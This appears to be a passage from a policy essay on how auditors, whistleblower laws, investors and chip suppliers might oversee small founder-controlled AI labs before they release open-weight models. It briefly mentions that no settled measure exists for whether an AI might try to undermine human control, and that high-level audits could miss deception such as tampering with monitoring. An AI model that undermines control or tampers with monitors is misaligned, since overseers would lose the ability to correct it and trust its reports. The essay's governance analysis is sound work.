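Size doesn't explain these differences very well. MiniMax and DeepSeek are both small next to Google, but on FORTRESS's harmful prompts, MiniMax M2.7 scored 86.3%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 65.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. Thinking Machines published these scores in two of its own model cards, so some caution is sensible, but a 50-point gap between two small labs is hard to dismiss. It suggests that safeguards depend heavily on what a lab's leaders choose to spend time on, which may be one person's decision in a founder-controlled lab.

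SSI can't be included in the comparison because it has no known public model. It may test its models more thoroughly than any of these labs, or hardly at all. The marginal-risk standard doesn't help assess SSI either, because it applies only to release decisions, and SSI may not have to make one for years.

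## Audits and employee reports

SSI has no public model for outsiders to test, so they can learn how carefully the lab works only from someone who has been inside, such as an auditor it lets in or an employee who speaks up. Labs that publish their models also need audits and employee reports, because a downloaded model doesn't show which safety tests its developer skipped.

### How an audit differs from an invited test

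An external tester tries to get a model to do something dangerous, while an auditor checks whether the developer's safety claims are true and its practices are good enough. The four outside organisations that examined Inkling only tested it. An auditor could have compared the testers' full results with the one sentence Thinking Machines published about them, and checked whether the version tested was the one people later downloaded.

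The most detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for auditors to examine a whole company, including its chips and how it makes decisions, because a true finding about one model can mislead people about the rest. A lab might guard its public product well while its staff use a stronger model with fewer restrictions. At SSI, the only model may be an internal one.

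Labs usually choose their own testers and negotiate confidential contracts with them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and forbid any payment that depends on the audit's result. They would also limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. But an auditor who wants more work from the lab would still have a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the audited company.

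Under this proposal, the full report would go to the board, senior executives and sometimes regulators, and the public would get a summary. At a founder-controlled lab, the contract should also require that the full report go to the main investors or a government office, because the directors may be unable to act on it.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of this is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, which is a serious problem for an audit of a lab that is trying to build superintelligence. An auditor of an open-weight release can start with simpler questions, such as whether the lab ran the biology tests it described, and on which version of the model.

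### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, and the auditor takes less on trust at each higher level. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
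| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training logs; records of chip use and release decisions; interviews across the company | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
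| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new cyberattacks. A level 2 auditor could report that it repeated a sample of the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule. For open-weight models, the second report would be far more useful, because it could reveal that a lab had published only its favourable results.

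Only level 1 was achievable when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are within a year of the best models, which probably includes Moonshot and may include Thinking Machines. They worry that small startups may lack the capacity even for level 1.

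A level 1 audit gives little information about a company as a whole unless the company does almost nothing besides develop the audited model. A lab with 100 people and one family of models comes closer to that than Google does, so the same money should buy more assurance at the small lab.

The proposal, which is mainly about closed models, would have auditors withdraw a certificate when a model changes. Withdrawal comes too late once a model's weights are public, so an audit of an open model has to finish before the release.

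### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much an outsider can learn from extensive access to a lab, although it did not cover the safety of a release. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

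The team learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models the company never released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this some of the most useful information in the assessment, because public launches don't show when a lab starts using a model to help build the next one.

METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its private report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but no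 outsider could have known how close the estimate was to two.

The redactions most weakened METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The benchmark evidence METR could publish gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method, and 1.4 times when other developers' models are included. METR's judgment also rests on evidence readers can't see. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers know where the gaps are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress should demand the full report.

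Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. A small lab could say the same, perhaps with more justification, because its research ideas may be most of what it owns. But METR was trying to measure the speed of Anthropic's research, and much of the evidence for that is bound to be secret. Biology test results reveal much less about how to build a model, so an auditor checking the safety of a release could probably publish more.

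An outside review's contract terms matter a great deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, but a less scrupulous lab with the same right could suppress every unfavorable review.

Reviewers can also disagree with a lab in public and still be invited back. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed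 the company's early-warning threshold.

The large labs are now expanding their work with outside assessors. Anthropic has given METR's team company equipment and workspace, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are involved. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks these fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Small labs are mostly missing from this work. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as its partners in past risk assessments.

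### What a lab of 100 people could afford

The best-funded small labs can easily afford an audit. At the top of the estimated range, a level 1 audit would cost $600,000, or 0.03% of the $2 billion Thinking Machines raised in 2025. Auditing all four models the company launched between July and November would cost at most $2.4 million, or 0.12%. But a startup with $20 million in the bank would spend 3% of its money on a single $600,000 audit.

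METR's work gives a rough check on these prices. Two and a half people worked for 11 weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, including overheads, the labour would cost roughly $210,000. Hands-on testing would add to that, since METR worked from records and interviews and never used the unreleased models.

An audit takes up a larger share of staff time at a small lab. Fifteen interviews would reach a tiny share of Anthropic's employees but about one in seven at a lab of 100. At three hours each, including preparation, the interviews would take only 45 hours. Setting up secure access and finding the records would probably take much longer. A level 2 auditor expects to see safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe) and records of who approved each release. A lab whose founders settle these things in conversation would have to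 start writing them down, which would be worth doing even without an audit.

The timing of audits is harder to fix, because a level 1 audit takes at least a few weeks and Thinking Machines planned to publish the weights of Inkling 2 Small about a week after launching it. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. An auditor could examine a small lab's decision-making once a year, then make a short check before each release to confirm that the lab had run the agreed tests on the right version.

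Small labs could also share some of the audit work. Those that publish open weights all need to know whether a new model is more dangerous than the best one already available. If they jointly paid for one set of tests and an outsider ran every model through it, each lab would pay less and the results would be easier to compare. An auditor who works for rivals might leak one lab's methods to another, but that risk is smaller when the auditor needs only the finished model.

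Government institutes could do this testing at public expense, which would help the startup with $20 million most. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already found problems before release that developers then fixed. An institute doesn't need the lab's repeat business, and it may have access to classified knowledge about weapons.

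It would not be an audit unless the institute could also inspect the lab's records and question its staff, and labs can decline to take part. The White House's August exemption for American open-weight models also gives Reflection and Thinking Machines less reason to expect a federal review. A subsidy doesn't remove the main obstacle at founder-controlled labs, which is that nobody can make the founder agree to an audit.

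### California's voluntary auditors

California has tried to give labs a reason to agree to audits through a law, SB 813, which creates government-accredited auditors called independent verification organisations. Labs don't have to use them. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the incentive is that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the lab over harm its AI caused.

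If an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital and the hospital sued the lab for negligence, the lab could show the court that an accredited auditor had examined its testing and found it sound. The hospital could still win, for example by showing that the lab ignored a new warning after the audit. This seems a sensible compromise, because guaranteed immunity would encourage labs to look for the most lenient auditor and do nothing beyond what that auditor required.

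But the incentive is fairly weak. An audit that found serious faults could help the hospital instead, so a lab that suspects it has problems may not want one. A founder who thinks a lawsuit is unlikely also gains little. The scheme will probably attract careful labs before the careless ones that most need an audit.

The criteria for choosing the auditors are not due until May 1, 2027, after Reflection reportedly plans to release its next model. Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to join a public registry and meet standards of independence. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and recommend whether verification should become mandatory. Illinois has already made verification mandatory for the largest developers, starting in 2028.

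### Employees who can leave

In a lab of 100 people, most of the technical staff will probably hear about a risky release before it happens. Some of them are also very hard to replace. If only three people fully understand the system that trains the models, a founder can't easily ignore all three.

Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left for Meta in October 2025. Three members of the founding team, including Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, left for OpenAI in January 2026. There is no public evidence that they left over safety, and rivals were offering top researchers enormous sums at the time. California law makes most non-compete agreements void, so engineers can generally leave for a competitor right away, which makes a threat to leave credible.

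The same departures show the limits of this power, since a famous lab with plenty of money can usually replace the people who leave. Murati named a new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, the day Zoph left. The lab still published Inkling six months later, though the losses may have delayed it.

Employees probably have more influence before they resign than after. If ten engineers told a founder that they would leave unless the lab finished its biology tests, waiting a month would set the lab back much less than replacing them. After they leave, they can no longer see what the lab is doing, and the people who remain may be less inclined to object. Staff can also use their influence against oversight, as OpenAI's did when they forced the board to reinstate Altman.

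### Employees who can report

An employee can warn someone outside the lab without resigning. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. But publishing a dangerous model is often legal, so engineers at AI labs also need protection for reporting dangers that don't involve a breach.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, forbids covered developers from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. These employees can report the danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. A contract can't take this right away. If an employee shows that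 reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

California's AI law gives whistleblower protection only to employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and may leave out an engineer who merely notices that the lab tested one version of a model and is about to publish another. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Moses considers the protections relatively good and improving them a low priority.

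Winshell's criticism applies especially to small labs. A large company may have hundreds of people whose jobs clearly involve safety, while a lab of 100 may have three. Other employees could argue that they share the responsibility because everyone at a small company does several jobs, but they would risk their careers on how a court reads the definition. Their employer may not even be covered, since the law applies only above a certain level of training compute. Inkling's pretraining by itself used far less than that.

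An employee who has seen a model explain how to make a pathogen can meet the requirement of a specific danger, but one who knows only that the lab skipped the biology tests can't, because nobody has found out what the model can do. Employees at the labs that test least may therefore have the least to report. A law could fix this by also protecting anyone who reports that a lab skipped a test it had promised to run.

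Anonymity is much harder to protect in a small team. If the attorney general asked a lab about a test result that 200 people had seen, the founder would have little idea who had reported it. If only five had seen it, the founder would suspect each of them, especially the one who had argued against the release in a meeting. Removing the name of whoever made the report wouldn't help much.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to pass reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. Small labs below the revenue threshold have no such duty. An internal channel would also be of limited use where the founder controls the board, since the person reading a complaint may have made the decision it concerns.

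A small lab could make reporting safer by sending every safety result to all technical staff. If a result leaked, there would be dozens of possible sources instead of five, and more people could spot a mistake in the results. However, this would increase the risk that someone passes the results to a rival. The lab could also let staff raise concerns with an outside lawyer, who could combine several people's reports and remove details that only one of them knew before passing the warning on.

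## What investors can demand

A founder who controls the board can refuse an audit, but a lab that trains frontier models has to raise money repeatedly. Investors could require safety terms in the contracts for each funding round, and some of those terms would bind the company however many votes the founder has.

In a typical round, a lead investor and the founder agree on a price and the main terms. The investor then checks the company (due diligence) while the lawyers write the full contracts. Most American rounds start from model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (2026), and an investor who wants something extra can ask for a side letter.

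| Part of the deal | What a safety version would let an investor see or stop | Does it survive founder control? |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | See past test results and question the safety staff | Yes, but it ends when the investor pays |
| Information rights | See new test results, skipped tests and incidents | Yes, as a contract with the company |
| Protective provision | Stop a release by refusing consent | Yes, if investors vote separately from the founder |
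| Board seat | See board papers and vote against a release | The access does, but the founder can outvote the director |
| Observer seat | See board papers and argue, without a vote | Yes, though companies can usually exclude observers from sensitive discussions |
| Money paid in stages | Hold back the next payment | Yes, until the last payment |
| Side letter | Any of these rights, for one investor | Usually, and other investors can't normally waive it |

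Due diligence is probably an outsider's best chance to look inside a secretive lab. SSI has published almost nothing about its research, but it reportedly showed some of it to Nvidia before Nvidia invested. An investor with that access could ask to see every dangerous-capability result and to interview the safety staff without the founder present. But it would learn only about existing models, and the lab will use the new money to train better ones.

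Large investors usually have information rights, which entitle them to regular accounts and a yearly budget. They could also demand safety results, which would take the lab little extra work to provide. These rights usually come with a duty of confidentiality, though. An investor who read something alarming could complain to the founder or refuse to invest again, but couldn't warn anyone else unless the contract allowed it.

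A protective provision is a contract term that requires investors' consent for certain company decisions. These usually include selling the company and issuing shares with better rights than the existing ones. Investors typically vote on these decisions as a separate class, so a founder can't outvote them even with shares that carry 100 votes each. If the provision also covered publishing a model's weights, investors could block the release.

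Founders of the most sought-after AI companies are pushing for weaker investor rights. *When Everyone Wants In* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's account of these deals, describes investors' vetoes shrinking. For example, an investor might be able to block a sale of the company only if the sale would return less than an agreed multiple of the money invested. Some founders also get their own vetoes, including over future financing, which could let them turn away a new investor with stricter terms.

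Investors can gain leverage that doesn't depend on board votes by paying in stages. A fund could pay $100 million now and commit to paying another $100 million once the lab has written down which test results would stop a release. A founder who controls the board would still have to meet that condition to get the second payment. Goodwin reports that some AI startups now agree to two rounds at once, with a higher price for the second fixed in advance. Investors in these deals usually give up a chance to renegotiate, but they could make the second payment depend on a safety condition.

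The "management rights letter", a side letter between a venture fund and a company, shows how a new investment term could spread. American pension law restricts venture funds that hold a lot of pension money, but a fund can avoid the restrictions by having a contractual right to influence the companies it invests in. Funds therefore routinely ask for the letter, which lets them consult managers and inspect records. Founders sign it without much argument because nearly every fund asks for it.

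### A sample term

A safety term for a lab that publishes open weights might look like this in plain words:

> At least 30 days before publishing any model's weights, the company will give each major investor written notice and a report from an outside tester. The tester will examine both the version the company plans to publish and a copy trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and will list the important tests that nobody ran. If the report finds that the model gives clearly more help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks than any model people can already download, the company will wait another 60 days. Any investor may show the report to the government's AI testing office. Investors can't waive this term for one another, and a court may order the company to comply with it.

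Standard contracts often let a majority of investors give up a right for all of them, so without the ban on waivers, a lead investor close to the founder could cancel the term the week before a launch. The court order matters because an investor who sued after publication would struggle to show a financial loss.

The founder would still make the final decision after the waiting period, but the investors would have up to 90 days to argue, and a government office could learn about the problem while the weights were still private. The term would have no effect at SSI unless the lab published a model, so the trigger there would have to be something like staff starting to use a model much stronger than the last one.

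### Why a founder can choose the easiest money

An investor who asks for such a term may lose the deal to one who doesn't. The data company Crunchbase calculated that more than 40% of the money in startups' earliest rounds at the start of 2026 went into rounds of $100 million or more (cited in Garfinkle, 2026). One new frontier lab, Humans&, raised $480 million in its first round.

The AI lab Mirendil launched in June with $200 million at a valuation of about $1 billion. By November it had raised another $1 billion, after reports of talks at a $5 billion valuation (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). An investor who wanted a month to study Mirendil's safety plans would have needed a fifth of the time between the two announcements.

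Thinking Machines' 2025 funding round shows how much investors will concede. Investors valued the lab at $10 billion, not counting the nearly $2 billion they were putting in, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), although the lab had yet to release a product. The reported terms gave founder Mira Murati control of the board, and no report of them mentions a safety condition.

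Don Butler, a venture investor whom Garfinkle interviewed, explained why accepting this could be sensible. If the lab disappointed, a company like Microsoft might still pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team. Investors' shares normally carry a liquidation preference, so they would be repaid before the founders and staff received anything. They were in effect buying an option on the next Google at little risk. An investor who thinks this way has little reason to fight over the board, and even less reason to fight over release dates.

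Investors have been similarly keen on SSI, whose valuation reportedly rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in April 2025, with no product at either date. Its contracts with them are private, so they may have safety rights that nobody has reported.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Competition is one reason investors seldom make safety demands. Another is that a safety delay can be a bad bet for a fund even when it is a good one for everyone else.

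Suppose a fund owns a $100 million stake in a lab, with a 10% chance of returning fifty times its cost and a 90% chance of returning nothing. Delaying a launch for safety testing would cut the chance of that return to 8%, because a rival might launch first. It would also cut the risk of the lab's model causing a catastrophe that destroys the company from 1% to 0.5%.

- Expected return without the delay: 10% × 50 × $100 million = $500 million
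- Expected return with the delay: 8% × 50 × $100 million = $400 million
- Expected saving from the lower risk: 0.5% × $500 million = $2.5 million

By delaying, the fund gives up $100 million to save at most about $2.5 million. The saving is small because the stake a catastrophe could destroy is worth only $500 million on average, assuming a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the lab succeeds. If catastrophes happened only when the lab would otherwise have been a huge success, the saving could reach $25 million (0.5% × $5 billion), which is still less than the fund gives up.

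Limited liability lets the fund leave the rest of the harm out of its calculation. Shareholders don't normally have to pay for damage a company does, so the fund can lose at most its $100 million, even if the catastrophe costs other people a trillion dollars.

Society's calculation is different, though it doesn't favour every delay. Suppose the fund owns a tenth of the lab, so all shareholders together lose $1 billion of expected return. Halving the 1% risk is then worth that loss if the catastrophe would do more than $200 billion of damage ($1 billion ÷ 0.5%). A serious pandemic would easily exceed that, but a cyberattack on a few hospitals would not. The true threshold is probably lower, because a rival would gain much of what the lab's shareholders lose.

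The result also depends on how much the delay lowers the chance of success. Each percentage point of that chance is worth $50 million to this fund, so a saving of $2.5 million would justify losing only 0.05 percentage points, from 10% to 9.95%. A three-month halt would surely lower the chance by more than that. Thirty days' notice might not, if the lab did the testing while preparing the launch and selling access to the model on its own servers. Investors are therefore much more likely to accept low-cost information requirements than an open-ended power to delay.

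Investors are also discouraged from asking for test reports because an investor that receives a bad one and does nothing will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know.

### Risk-seeking governance

The illustration assumes, correctly, that one or two companies usually produce most of a venture capital fund's gains. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) builds a theory of investors' behaviour on this pattern. A good fund typically depends on one or two companies that grow at least tenfold. The very best funds have more failures than good ones, along with one or two companies that grow thirtyfold.

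Broughman and Wansley use the term "monitor model" for the older view that investors sit on boards, invest in stages and replace weak chief executives to stop founders from wasting investors' money. They doubt that this model still describes the industry. Founders keep their jobs for longer, and some well-known investment firms have promised never to remove one. Broughman and Wansley think competition among investors may explain part of the change but probably not all of it, because founders would also want monitoring, at the right price, if it made companies more valuable.

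In their alternative, a fund can accept that most of its companies will fail because it spreads its money over many, while a founder has only one company and might prefer a safer path to a smaller success. Investors therefore offer a tacit bargain in which the founder pursues the high-risk strategy and in return gets a chance to sell some shares early, job security and a soft landing if the company fails.

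The liquidation preference also encourages founders to take risks. Suppose investors put in $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, on ordinary terms. If the company later sells for $2 billion, the investors take all of it. If it sells for $12 billion, the founders and staff get $10 billion. Since a safe, modest sale is worth nothing to the founders, they have good reason to gamble on a bigger success even at poor odds.

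Nobody outside the bargain between investors and founders agreed to the risk or gets paid for bearing it. Broughman and Wansley (2023) write in a summary for Columbia Law School's blog that investors "skip monitoring, indulge self-dealing, and push managers to take risks".

This theory fits AI labs only in part, because it assumes that founders start out more cautious than their investors. That seems right for SSI, whose founders promised to resist commercial pressure, but less true of a founder who already wants to race. If the theory is even partly right, though, terms that can only reveal information or delay a release are safer than giving investors control of the board, because investors can't use them to make a careful founder go faster.

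### FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is the clearest recent case of investors putting in a lot of money while asking for almost no oversight. FTX raised $1.9 billion before it collapsed in November 2022 (MacLellan, *Investor Chamath Palihapitiya once advised Sam Bankman-Fried to form a board*, 2022). Its directors at the end were its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and two employees, and they held no meetings.

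One potential investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, did ask FTX for more oversight. His firm studied the company, and its first recommendation was to form a proper board. By his account, someone at FTX phoned and swore at him in response. He didn't invest, but plenty of others did, so FTX could refuse and still raise money.

Singapore's state fund Temasek spent eight months on due diligence on FTX and reviewed audited accounts that showed a profit, according to Fortune (2022). It then bought less than 1% of the company, and none of FTX's big-name backers received a board seat. Due diligence covers only the questions an investor asks, and only up to the day it invests. When John Ray, a restructuring expert, took over FTX, he wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" (Fortune, 2022). One of his first moves was to appoint five independent directors.

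The investors could bear the loss. The venture firm Sequoia had put $150 million from a $6.5 billion fund into FTX, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Venture Backers Look to Deflect Crypto Diligence Scrutiny*. That is 2.3% of the fund. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), Sequoia told its own backers, "We are in the business of taking risk." FTX's customers had not chosen to take that risk, and the collapse left them billions of dollars short.

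Most of FTX's investors badly wanted a stake in the company and didn't insist on board oversight, which is about the most ordinary request an investor can make. A board might not have caught Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. But investors in AI labs are likely to behave the same way, and they are even less likely to insist on a biology test.

### Pledges and questionnaires

In November 2023, nearly three dozen venture firms signed voluntary AI commitments organised by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs, with feedback from the Biden administration. InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* (2023) lists forecasting AI's risks and testing products for safety among the commitments.

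Under the draft described in Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), firms would "consider" certain commitments during due diligence and encourage their companies to do the same. A firm could do both and still fund a lab that refused to make the commitments.

More recent efforts have mostly produced questions for investors to ask. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) announced a due diligence toolkit that covers topics such as data, suppliers and dependence on other companies' models. Its questions suit a startup building an app better than a lab training its own frontier model, but the toolkit would still be a useful place to add a question about dangerous-capability tests.

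In a follow-up survey of 56 venture investors, 73% thought companies with more responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially (Fehlinger, *Pioneering VC Survey*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the organisers sent the survey to networks of investors who already cared about responsible or socially useful investing.

*Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, from the security-focused venture firm Paladin Capital Group, goes somewhat further. It urges investors to keep criminals and hostile states from exploiting the technology they fund, and to "insist on a vigorous monitoring and management program" for as long as they own a company. These principles are also voluntary, but they call for the continued monitoring that a lab releasing several models a year needs.

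Financing contracts rarely become public, so a lab may have accepted binding safety terms without anyone reporting it. The best-known safety arrangement that AI investors have accepted is Anthropic's trust, which the company's founders proposed. Investors seem more willing to accept limits proposed by a founder they want to back than to demand limits themselves.

Jamaal Glenn, an investor whom MacLellan interviewed after FTX collapsed, suggested that large investors and banks should jointly press private companies to appoint outside directors. This would address the main problem, which is that a founder can simply pick the one investor who doesn't ask. The investors would need legal advice, because an agreement among competing funds to refuse certain deals could break antitrust law. Fan and Nguyen would instead change corporate law to require a board-level safety committee at every AI startup,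 so that investors would no longer have to bargain for one.

### The investors behind the investors

Venture funds get most of their money from pension funds, university endowments and other institutions, known as limited partners. These backers could require a fund to demand safety terms. In a study of American and European limited partners, 75% said that failing to deal with the harms of data and AI was a significant long-term investment risk (Fehlinger, 2025, *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*). But only 19% thought they had the expertise to develop a policy on these harms, and 88% were interested in having a set of questions to ask funds.

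The European Investment Fund and the American firm StepStone were among the large backers that voiced concern around the Paris AI summit in 2025, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. More concretely, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which campaigns on military uses of AI, wants pension funds to make their investments conditional on safeguards and to write human rights checks into their contracts with fund managers. The same method would work for dangerous-capability tests. Judging by the management rights letter, a requirement that starts with pension money can end up in almost every deal.

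Limited partners in venture funds also get early information about AI labs. Dina reported that the details of Thinking Machines' latest fundraising talks came from a briefing Andreessen Horowitz gave its limited partners. A pension fund at that briefing could have asked what the lab tests before it publishes model weights.

These backers seem to have limited leverage. American pension funds awarded $9.25 billion to venture capital in 2025, 39% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *US, Europe pensions increase venture capital mandates* (2026). But private equity-backed rounds of at least $1 billion totaled $179 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), and a year of new pension money would have covered about a twentieth of that. A lab can also turn to investors who don't answer to pension funds in this way, such as Nvidia, which would reportedly supply half of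 Thinking Machines' next round.

Limited partners who make demands may also fear losing their place in the best funds. OpenAI and Anthropic took more than 60% of the venture money committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). A fund that owns shares in the next such company can choose its limited partners, much as the company chose its investors.

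### When investors do act

Investors can sometimes get their way even against a founder who controls the votes. In June 2017, after a series of scandals at Uber, five major shareholders demanded that its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. He and his allies reportedly held most of the votes, but he resigned within a day. Uber needed its investors' goodwill to raise money and eventually sell shares to the public.

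A planned share sale in 2019 weakened Adam Neumann's control of the office-rental company WeWork. His shares carried 20 votes each. When stock market investors balked, the company cut that to 10 and then to 3, and he stepped down as chief executive.

A lab that hopes to go public has similar reasons to behave well. American law can make a company, its directors and the banks selling its shares liable for misleading statements in the offering documents. The banks' lawyers will want evidence for any safety claim, and a lab that kept no record of its tests will have little to give them. Investors also care about their reputations. Sequoia apologised to its backers over FTX, and American regulators reportedly examined how FTX's investors had vetted the company.

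These pressures work best on problems that investors can already see and that threaten the value of their shares. At Uber and WeWork, investors applied pressure after months of bad news. A lab about to publish a dangerous model may have had no bad news, and the weights will already be public when it starts.

Staff departures are one warning sign that investors do notice. After Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta, Axios' *Venture capital faces new challenge from AI founders* (2025) suggested that investors add key-person terms, which would let them back out if essential people quit. A safety version could suspend the next payment if the lab's head of safety resigned or was dismissed shortly before a release. Axios noted that tougher terms may clash with the industry's "founder friendly" culture, but this one would at least address a concern investors already have.

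### When their leverage peaks

Founders of ordinary startups have the least leverage in the early rounds, when they have little to show and few offers. Goodwin finds that founders of the most sought-after AI companies instead have the most leverage in the first institutional round or even earlier. At that stage, a famous researcher can raise money on reputation and has no product results that could disappoint investors.

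Investors gain more leverage over such a lab once it has spent its first funding, needs much more for the next training run and has released models that people can compare with its rivals'. They have the most leverage if the lab has to sell shares for less than the previous price. Fan and Nguyen describe how new investors can then insist on appointing a new board and stripping earlier investors of their special rights. A founder's power to veto new financing gives little protection if the lab would otherwise run out of cash.

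In late 2025, Thinking Machines wanted up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. Several founders then left, and by September 2026 the valuation under discussion was about $40 billion. The lab was still preparing the round on November 6, as Стаценко reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. The lab is hardly desperate at that valuation, but it has waited about a year for the money. Before they sign, its investors have a better chance of getting 30 days' notice and a test report than they had in 2025.

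Waiting for a founder's bargaining position to weaken is a poor plan, though, because the lab may release several models in the meantime. Goodwin also warns that terms agreed when one side is strongest tend to outlast that side's advantage. This could improve safety if a founder offered the sample term in the first round, since later investors usually expect at least the rights earlier ones have.

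## What cloud and chip suppliers can see and refuse

A founder who dislikes one investor's terms can often find another investor, but much of the money raised will go to the few companies that sell or rent AI chips. One of these suppliers could stop a training run by refusing to deliver, even if it had no vote on the lab's board. It would also know some things about the lab that investors don't, though very little about whether the lab's models are dangerous.

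### How a small lab gets its chips

The simplest way for a lab to get computing power is to rent chips by the hour from a cloud company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or CoreWeave, which suits short experiments. For a long training run, a lab usually reserves a cluster of thousands of chips in one place with very fast connections between them, as in Reflection's deal for Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre.

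A lab can also deal directly with a chip maker. In March 2026 Nvidia invested an undisclosed sum in Thinking Machines, and the two companies agreed to deploy a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems over several years. In April 2025 Google agreed to supply SSI with TPUs, the AI chips Google designs.

A gigawatt is a lot of computing power for about 100 people. If each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a gigawatt would run 400,000 chips. Building that capacity costs about $50 billion by common industry estimates, or 25 times what Thinking Machines raised in 2025. Others will have to pay for most of it, and the supplier may well be one of them.

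### What a supplier learns

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud company can find out without reading a customer's code or data.

| Question | Can the cloud company answer it? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Yes, if it checks who owns and runs the company |
| How many chips is it using, and for how long? | Yes, from billing records |
| Is it training a model or serving one to users? | Probably, for large jobs |
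| How much arithmetic has the job taken? | Yes, approximately |
| What data is the model learning from? | No |
| Could the model help someone make a pathogen? | No |
| Did the lab run its safety tests? | No |

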